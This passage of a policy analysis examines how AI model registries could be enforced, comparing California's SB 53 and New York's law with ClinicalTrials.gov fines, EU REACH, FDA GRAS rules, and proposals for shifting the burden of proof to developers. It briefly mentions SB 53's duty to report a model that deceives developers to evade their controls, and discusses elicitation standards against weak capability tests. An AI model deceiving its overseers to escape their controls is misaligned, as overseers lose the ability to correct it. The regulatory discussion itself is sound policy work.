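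These older laws give the state stronger remedies than SB 53 does. SB 53's penalty section allows only a fine, whereas a court can order a company to end a public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and the state can argue that a misleading statement was a separate violation for each customer it reached. With 400 violations, the maximum would equal SB 53's cap. A court would be unlikely to multiply $2,500 by every user of ChatGPT, but the state still has much more room to negotiate than under SB 53.

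SB 53's reporting rules were also poorly suited to the attack on Hugging Face. Developers must report only certain incidents, mostly those that cause death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, but only if this significantly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a state emergency official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it that month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

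SB 53's ban on false statements may still be useful despite the suit. Some of OpenAI's assurances might fall under it, and the state could have avoided the ban only because it did not want to argue about good faith for a $1 million fine. But if the attorney general uses general laws in the first big case, developers will probably give those laws more attention than SB 53. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that eight other states also sued OpenAI under their laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices, on 14 October 2026. New York's AI law expressly leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance.

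General consumer law can't fully replace a registry's own penalties, because it works best against statements that customers see. If a developer lies in a confidential dossier, the state may struggle to show that the lie misled any customer. SB 53's ban on false statements isn't limited to public ones, so it could cover a false summary that a developer sends privately to the state, but a court could impose at most $1 million per violation.

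### ClinicalTrials.gov and the fines nobody paid

Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and usually to post the results within a year of collecting the main data. The FDA can fine sponsors that don't comply. The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to more than $14,000 by 2024, so a sponsor that is a year late in posting one trial's results could owe more than $5 million.

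Many sponsors missed the deadline anyway. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably subject to the law. Sponsors had reported results within a year for only 13% of them, and at any time for 38%. A 2017 regulation clarified which trials the law covered. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) then found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all.

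FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful of these notices and had not fined anyone. The daily fine starts only if the sponsor fails to correct the problem within 30 days of a notice, so sponsors owed nothing for almost every late trial.

Reporting improved between the two studies without any fines, though the studies used different samples. Clearer rules and public embarrassment probably helped. Companies also reported more reliably than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, perhaps because they had staff assigned to it. These figures don't show how much fines would have improved reporting, but a third of the trials in the later study still had no results. FDA also sent less formal warning letters, and most of the sponsors that received one went on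 to file. This suggests that a modest warning letter can do more than a huge fine that is never imposed, although FDA chose which sponsors to warn.

New York's daily fine also requires notice and a hearing, so an official has to start the process. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a unit in November to enforce the rest of the law and was still recruiting for it. In California, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A registry could avoid much of this uncertainty by automatically sending a notice on the day a document is late, and by publishing every notice, fine and decision not to fine.

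### Saying less to stay safe

A developer can avoid filing false statements by filing vague ones or none. Suppose one company files 50 precise claims about its model. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one is false. Another company writes only that it "takes biological risks seriously", which can't be proved wrong. A third never tested its model, so it has no results to misreport. If the law punishes only false statements, the first company is the most likely to be penalized.

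Fining companies for breaking their own promises creates a similar problem. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of possible breaches of SB 53. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require (Fortune, 2026). In September it said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project could make these allegations only because OpenAI's commitments were specific enough to compare with what it did.

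New York once had a better answer. An earlier version of its law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, banned knowing omissions as well as false statements. It also made developers keep records of their tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The current version of that section contains neither rule. It still bans misleading statements, so a developer that reports a low score and hides ten high ones may be breaking the law, but a developer that reports no scores at all is harder to accuse of misleading anyone. (The change wasn't entirely a loss. The old ban applied only to what a developer did knowingly, whereas the new one can also cover carelessness.)

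Under *Cal. Health & Saf. Code § 78470*, part of California's law on hazardous substances, anyone who intentionally or negligently makes a false statement in a required report faces a fine of up to $25,000 a day. Failing to provide requested information carries the same fine, so staying silent doesn't avoid the penalty. At the maximum daily rate, the fine would exceed SB 53's $1 million cap after 40 days. The EU's AI Act is closer to this model than American AI laws are, because it punishes incomplete answers as well as false ones. But its specific fines for bad information apply to replies to an authority's requests, so the authority first has to ask the right question.

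A registry should require particular tests and make developers fill each field with a result or "not tested". It should also set a minimum level of elicitation, or developers will meet the requirement with weak tests. The registry should penalise an unexplained blank at least as heavily as an inaccurate number. A developer should face a smaller penalty for a precise claim that turns out to be slightly wrong than for refusing to make one.

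### Letting developers correct themselves

After Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access in July 2026, it found a fourth in records that its first search had missed, and it searched hundreds of millions more transcripts. If the law had automatically fined it for every incorrect count, the cheapest option would have been to stop looking.

The good-faith exception can protect a developer whose original statement was reasonable, but it doesn't clearly address what happens if the developer later discovers that the statement was false. New York's section on transparency reports sets no deadline for correcting such a statement. Developers in New York, California and Illinois may amend their incident reports, but doing so doesn't guarantee a lower fine.

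Since the 1990s, EPA has offered to reduce fines for polluters that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and normally fixes it within 60 can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and it excludes repeat offenders and companies that confess only after an inspection has begun.

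All these conditions would suit an AI registry. If the full fine is $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 40%, a developer that stays silent can expect to pay $40 million on average, so it will confess only if confessing costs less. But if confessing cost nothing, a developer could file a false claim, launch early, earn its $30 million in profit and then confess. The registry should therefore waive most of the fine but keep the power to recover the profit. It should also end the discount once the auditor tells the developer which claims are in the sample, or developers will wait to see the sample before deciding what to correct.

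### Consequences beyond the fine

A registry whose fines are capped low can make violations expensive in other ways. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) shows that regulators can get more compliance from small fines if they inspect past offenders more often and let them earn their way back to lighter treatment. Offenders then have a reason to comply beyond avoiding the next fine, because compliance also ends the extra inspections. Suppose a developer that files a false claim must pay for three years of full audits at $3.6 million a year, the invented figure used earlier. With a $1 million fine, getting caught would cost it $11.8 million, which is much more than the fine alone but still too little to deter a lie worth $30 million.

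This penalty works better for ordinary claims and small systems than for frontier models, because an auditor should check a frontier model's critical claims every time anyway. The registry should also reserve it for careless or deliberate errors. Otherwise, one honest mistake could bring years of extra work.

Suspending a developer's registration is the only one of these penalties that would seriously threaten the largest companies. If a model brings in a fifth of a $50 billion company's annual revenue, taking it off sale for a week costs the company about $190 million in revenue. Volkswagen confessed after a year of excuses partly because EPA refused to approve its 2016 models. But hospitals and businesses may depend on an AI model by the time the registry discovers the lie, which would make officials hesitate to switch it off. A more believable threat is to stop the developer from releasing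 its next model, or from using the disputed model for the dangerous task, until it corrects the filing. New York bans developers from operating without a current registration, but the section that creates the registry mentions only fines and unpaid charges as penalties and doesn't expressly allow the office to suspend a registration.

### Signatures and whistleblowers

An executive who signs a false filing has something personal to lose. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of American public companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the violation was wilful. An AI registry could require the chief executive and head of safety to certify that the dossier includes every run of the required tests and that the released model is the one the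 company tested. They shouldn't have to certify that the model is safe, because nobody can know that, and a lawyer would qualify the statement until it meant very little.

A signature is weak evidence without records to support it. When the FDA inspected the Chinese laboratory Jiangsu Kerbio in 2025, the laboratory had signed statements for 63 studies but evidence of audits for only three. The certificate should also cover omissions. An Illinois bill, separate from SB 315, would require this for certain filings about agreements with federal agencies (Illinois General Assembly).

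Employees can reveal things that a re-test or a signed form won't, such as an unfavourable run that a manager left out. If a whistleblower raises the chance of punishment from 10% to 40%, the fine needed to deter the $30 million lie falls from $300 million to $75 million. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation or a specific, substantial danger. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed and weakened the protections.

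California's general labour law narrows this gap for employees by protecting any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. An engineer outside the safety team who saw a colleague falsify a score could probably rely on it. The same engineer might have no protection for reporting a serious danger that broke no law, and an outside tester on contract might have none in either case. California and Illinois require large developers to share internal reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*.

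Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone with valuable shares in the company they would be reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. A single SB 53 violation could not meet that condition, because the maximum fine is exactly $1 million. Even if California copied the scheme without the minimum, the whistleblower would get at most $300,000, which is probably much less than a senior researcher would risk by speaking up.

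## Who must prove what: shifting the burden of proof to the developer

Fines and whistleblowers help when somebody can show that a filing is false. But many claims about AI models cannot be proved or disproved. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must supply evidence and who loses when it is missing or inconclusive.

### Producing evidence and persuading someone

Lawyers distinguish a duty to produce evidence from a duty to persuade. Suppose a developer files a virology test, an auditor repeats it and gets a conflicting result, and neither can explain the conflict. The developer has met its duty to produce evidence. If it must also persuade the registry that its model is harmless, it has failed and must treat the model as dangerous. If the registry must prove that the model is dangerous, the registry has failed and the developer can sell the model as it is.

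What happens to a product when evidence is missing shows who has the duty to persuade. A new medicine without clinical trials stays off the market, so the drug company has both the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade. In California, a large developer may release a model even if its published risk assessments are inconclusive, and the attorney general has to prove a violation before a court will impose a fine.

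### "No data, no market" in practice

The REACH rule "No data, no market" is much less strict in practice than it sounds. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which has that heading, forbids companies to make or sell a chemical in the EU if it lacks a registration that REACH requires. This makes REACH appear to treat chemicals much as drug laws treat medicines.

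ECHA has three weeks to check that a new registration is complete, and if it raises no objection in that time, the company can start production. Above 100 tonnes a year, a registration can be complete without results from the more demanding tests, because the company can submit proposals for those tests instead. The chemical can therefore go on sale before the tests are done.

*Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten et al., 2020), a report for the German Environment Agency, reports that ECHA, in its early years, gave registration numbers to dossiers with no meaningful content. Some companies had filled the fields with more or less arbitrary results from Google searches. ECHA later made the completeness check stricter, but companies kept the numbers they already had, even if an update revealed that the original dossier had been incomplete.

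Once a company has its registration number, ECHA has to find any missing information and order the company to supply it. Führ and colleagues cite an estimate that a compliance check takes 461 days on average. The company can then correct the problem by supplying what the law required at the start, and it keeps the right to sell in the meantime.

This rewards delay. Suppose a missing study costs €1 million, and a company that leaves it out has a 20% chance of ever having to do it, six years late. At 7% interest, the expected cost of leaving it out is about €130,000 in today's money. A competitor that obeyed the law paid the full million before it sold anything. (The figures are invented, but Führ and colleagues make the same point when they call the system an open invitation to free-riders.)

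### Revoking a registration

The obvious remedy is to cancel the registrations of companies that don't supply the data. Führ and colleagues argue that ECHA can already withdraw a registration number it should never have assigned, because EU courts have accepted that public bodies may correct their own unlawful decisions. They would still prefer an explicit rule. Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions* summarises an ECHA paper that takes a narrower view of its powers. ECHA revokes registrations in some situations, but says it can't revoke one on the grounds that a company has ignored the final decision from an evaluation.

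Both views can be right, depending on the dossier. ECHA assigned a number by mistake when it accepted a dossier full of search results, because that dossier was incomplete. But a dossier with a weak argument for skipping a test may have been complete, and ECHA would probably need a new legal power to take back its number.

In April 2025 the European Commission circulated drafts that would have created this power and limited each registration to ten years, according to H2 Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, thought ten years too long. In *EEB Comments on REACH Revision options presented at CARACAL 54* (2025), it asked for three to five years, with renewal only for dossiers that meet the legal requirements. Industry disliked the idea altogether, and a trade press headline listed in Food Packaging Forum's *REACH revision plans under criticism*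 called the ten-year limit a "bureaucratic monster".

An expiry date puts the burden back on the registrant, which loses the right to sell unless it acts. But the campaigners' version would overwhelm ECHA. REACH has about 68,500 registrations, so five-year renewals would mean judging about 13,700 a year, more than eleven times as many as ECHA's checks covered in 2025. Führ and colleagues suggest a less demanding rule, under which registrants would periodically confirm electronically that their data are still valid. That would give ECHA a dated statement to use against a company that had let its dossier go out of date, but no assurance that the data were ever good enough.

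None of these proposals has become law. The Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected a first version of the revision in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner told members of the European Parliament that there would be no proposal (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). She said it was the wrong time to reopen REACH because companies needed legal certainty. The Commission can still change the technical annexes through a committee of member states, but by September 2026 it was unclear which changes it would pursue. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) covers the options. Revocation and expiry dates would almost certainly require a change to the main text.

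The Commission has promised stricter enforcement instead, especially against imports. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes a recent project in which inspectors from 29 countries made 2,603 checks. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The project was targeted, so the rate for all imports may be lower, but the unregistered substances had reached Europe with no data.

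### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

American food law has a much larger gap. A company needs FDA approval to use a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for that use. This exemption is called GRAS, for "generally recognized as safe". The company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

Under the law, a company that gets this wrong is selling an unapproved additive, but in practice the FDA has to discover that the ingredient exists, obtain the evidence and show that experts don't agree on its safety. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators in January 2025 that GRAS treats a new chemical as "innocent until proven guilty", according to JD Supra's *FDA’s Focus on Self-Affirmed GRAS*. That March, as health secretary, he directed the FDA to stop companies from marketing these ingredients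 without notifying the agency.

In August 2026, the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling an ingredient that they had themselves judged to be generally recognized as safe, with seven exceptions (Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*). But a company could start selling before the FDA had reviewed its notice. The FDA does not maintain that a missing notice would by itself make the food unlawful, only that it would be a reason to look at the ingredient sooner (Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, 2026). For ingredients already on sale, companies could file a short report without the safety data (Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*).

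The proposal therefore requires companies to produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion with the FDA. The agency may not be able to go further. In 2016 it acknowledged that Congress had not expressly authorized it even to require these notices, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* predicts a serious challenge in court. The public can comment until 9 December 2026. If the FDA then adopts the rule unchanged, companies will have about 20 months from its publication to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*.

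An AI registry faces the same problem whenever developers decide for themselves that their systems are exempt. That is why it matters that the EU kept the duty to register these systems in its high-risk database.

### Assuming the worst until the data arrive

A regulator that lacks data on a product has to assume something, and that assumption affects whether it will ever get the data. A company has nothing to gain from testing a product that the regulator already assumes is safe, but if the regulator assumes the worst, the company can improve its position by producing evidence. Legal scholars call the second approach an information-forcing default.

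Under REACH, a company with less test data applies a larger safety margin when it estimates a safe concentration in fresh water. If it has only short-term tests on algae, invertebrates and fish, it takes the lowest concentration that harmed half the organisms and divides it by 1,000. If it has long-term tests on all three, ECHA's guidance allows it to take the lowest concentration that had no effect and divide by only 10. Suppose the short-term figure is 10 milligrams per litre and the long-term figure is 1. The longer tests raise the estimated safe level from 0.01 to 0.1 milligrams per litre, which makes it easier for the company to show that its emissions are harmless.

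An AI registry could presume that a model has any dangerous ability it hasn't been tested for. Suppose the registry lists expert-level virology help as a dangerous ability, and a developer has built a model for programmers without ever testing its virology. While the presumption lasts, the developer must block detailed virology questions, verify the customers who need full access, and protect the model's parameters more closely. It expects these safeguards to cost $20 million and a thorough test to cost $2 million.

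| Developer's choice | Cost if the registry treats an untested ability as absent | Cost if the registry treats it as present |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $0 | $20 million |
| Tests, and the model lacks the ability | $2 million | $2 million |
| Tests, and the model has the ability | $22 million | $22 million |

In the middle column, not testing is always cheapest. In the last column, testing pays if the developer thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the result will clear the model. A less confident developer will skip the test and pay for the safeguards. The registry then learns nothing about the model's virology capabilities, but the safeguards still protect the public.

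But a low score is now worth $20 million to the developer, which gives it a strong motive to run a weak test. A score should lift the presumption only if the test meets a minimum standard of elicitation and the same testers have found a skill planted in a copy of the model. If the result is inconclusive, the safeguards should stay. The standard must also be achievable, because if no developer could meet it, all of them would pay for safeguards and none would test. This kind of presumption covers only the abilities that somebody has thought to list.

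Developers have already applied worst-case defaults to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. These companies could drop the practice whenever it became expensive, which is a reason to put it into law.

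### The EU's presumption above 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act contains a milder default. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that total, or of learning that it will.

With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments based on the model's specific characteristics. A developer might show, for example, that most of the computing went into generating video, and that the model does badly at science, programming and reasoning. The presumption stands unless the developer convinces the Commission.

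Below the threshold, the burden of proof falls on the Commission. It can still designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to justify the designation using criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users. A developer that reports 0.98 × 10^25 operations can therefore wait to see whether the Commission designates its model, instead of having to notify the Commission and argue any objection, as it would at 1.02 × 10^25.

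A developer that fails to rebut the presumption takes on extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft, but it can keep selling the model. This makes a crude presumption easier to justify, because a mistaken one only gives the developer some extra work. The presumption is also much weaker than the virology default, since the developer doesn't have to show that the model lacks any particular ability before leaving out a safeguard.

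### Bans on unregistered models

In their 2023 proposal, Hadfield and colleagues wanted a harsher penalty for staying off the registry. It would be unlawful to deploy an unregistered model, or for any company, government or individual to use its services. Customers could ask a developer for evidence of registration. The minimum penalty for deceptive or inadequate disclosure would be removal from the registry, which would make it illegal for any customer to keep using the model. McKernon and colleagues would also rely mainly on requiring third parties to use only registered models, with fines as a secondary measure.

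This is an efficient way to enforce registration. A hospital's lawyers will refuse to sign a contract for an unlisted model long before a state official hears about it. But customers can check only whether the model is listed, not whether the developer's evidence is sound. Neither proposal makes registration a licence, so a developer would have to supply information but not prove that its model was safe.

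A ban on use would also be unfair to ordinary people, who often can't tell which model runs inside an app. It would make more sense to put the duty on cloud companies, app stores and business customers, who can check a list and are far easier to hold to account.

New York's ban on operating without a current filing is aimed at developers, but the penalty clause in the New York State Senate text refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates such a model without one. A prosecutor might try to apply that clause to a New York company running somebody else's unregistered model. The clause is more naturally read as covering only developers, because only they must file and the daily fine runs until "the entity" files.

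In New York, whether a developer may operate depends on a form about names, owners and contacts. A developer that has never tested its model for any dangerous ability can file a perfect disclosure statement and operate. New York could change this without a new kind of law by adding a short list of required tests to the form.

### "Nobody can prove that a model is safe"

A duty to prove safety doesn't have to require certainty, because a burden of proof always comes with a standard. A civil court requires a claim to be more likely true than not, and a criminal court requires much more. Developers can object that the duty amounts to a ban because no amount of testing rules out every danger, but that would be true only if the standard were certainty.

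The right standard depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing the model has an expected cost of *pH*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is the better choice if

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If delay costs $30 million and a dangerous release would also cost $30 million, the developer needs to show only that the model is more likely safe than not. If a dangerous release would cost $3 billion, *p* must be below about 1%. A registry can't measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows why the same evidence might justify releasing a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice but not one that might help someone make a virus.

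METR concluded of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the risk was probably low but the evidence was inadequate. Whether Anthropic would win on those findings depends on the standard of proof. If a regulator had to prove danger, Anthropic would win easily. It would probably also win if it had to show that its conclusion was more likely right than wrong. Under a 1% standard it might well lose, even though METR had not found Anthropic's models dangerous.

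For a critical ability, the registry should publish a standard that a developer can meet before anyone runs a test. It should set a score that a fixed number of experts must fail to reach in a fixed time.

### Small firms and open models

A heavier burden of proof favours large companies. A $2 million test is 0.004% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, and 2% for one that takes in $100 million. Incumbents might welcome a rule that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

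The cost of testing is a real problem, but a smaller one for frontier models than for most products. Training with 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so anyone who can pay for that can probably pay for a few serious tests. A firm that builds on another company's model could cite the original tests and add evidence only about its own changes, much as chemical companies share studies. The registry could also offer free test questions and expert time, funded by the charge on large developers. It shouldn't lower the standard for small firms, because a model that can help someone make a virus is no less dangerous if its developer has few customers. New York and California come close to lowering it by exempting smaller developers from most of their rules.

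It is harder to say who should carry the burden of proof for an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. One company trains it, a second retrains it, a third removes its safeguards, and a fourth runs it for customers. The EU's guidelines treat whoever modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is sensible for major retraining, but removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of that amount.

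The original developer of an open model can't recall copies after release, so it should have to prove its case beforehand, based on what the model can do without safeguards. Presuming that a model has a dangerous ability unless the developer shows otherwise is also much tougher on open models. The developer of a closed model can leave virology untested and keep its filters on, but users can remove the filters from a downloaded model, so an unrebutted presumption would in effect forbid the release. If the presumption was wrong, researchers and small companies would lose a useful model. The presumption is still reasonable for a short list of catastrophic abilities, but it is too harsh for anything else. If someone uploads a model anonymously, the registry can place the burden of proof on the companies that host it or run it for customers.

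### The cost of delay

Holding a model back also does harm if the model would have found software flaws or helped doctors. If a registry took 461 days to review each model, as ECHA is estimated to take for a compliance check, developers would probably have replaced most models before the review finished. Requiring developers to persuade the registry before release is therefore practical only for a few claims, and only if the registry has staff who can reach a verdict in weeks.

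For other claims, the burden can start with the registry and shift when a check fails:

| Claim | Evidence the developer needs | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and training compute | Records that an official can inspect | No registration |
| Ordinary claim, such as a programming score | Its own test results and logs | The claim stands |
| Ordinary claim that has failed two re-tests | A result that an outsider has reproduced | The developer must withdraw the claim |
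| Absence of a critical dangerous ability | A thorough test that an outsider has reproduced before release | The safeguards stay on |

Under this arrangement, an honest developer can launch on time with 180 ordinary claims that nobody has checked. If a claim fails both a re-test and a repeat with new questions, the developer has to prove that claim and every other claim that depends on the same method. A fault in the software that marked the answers, for example, could put 30 scores in doubt.

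Shifting the burden of proof has to limit what the developer may do before it proves its claim. Otherwise, it will work like a REACH compliance check, in which the company gets a deadline and keeps selling. For example, if the failed claim was that the model refuses 85% of risky requests, the developer could have 30 days to prove it. During that time, it could sell the model only with an extra filter, which would stay in place if the developer didn't prove the claim.
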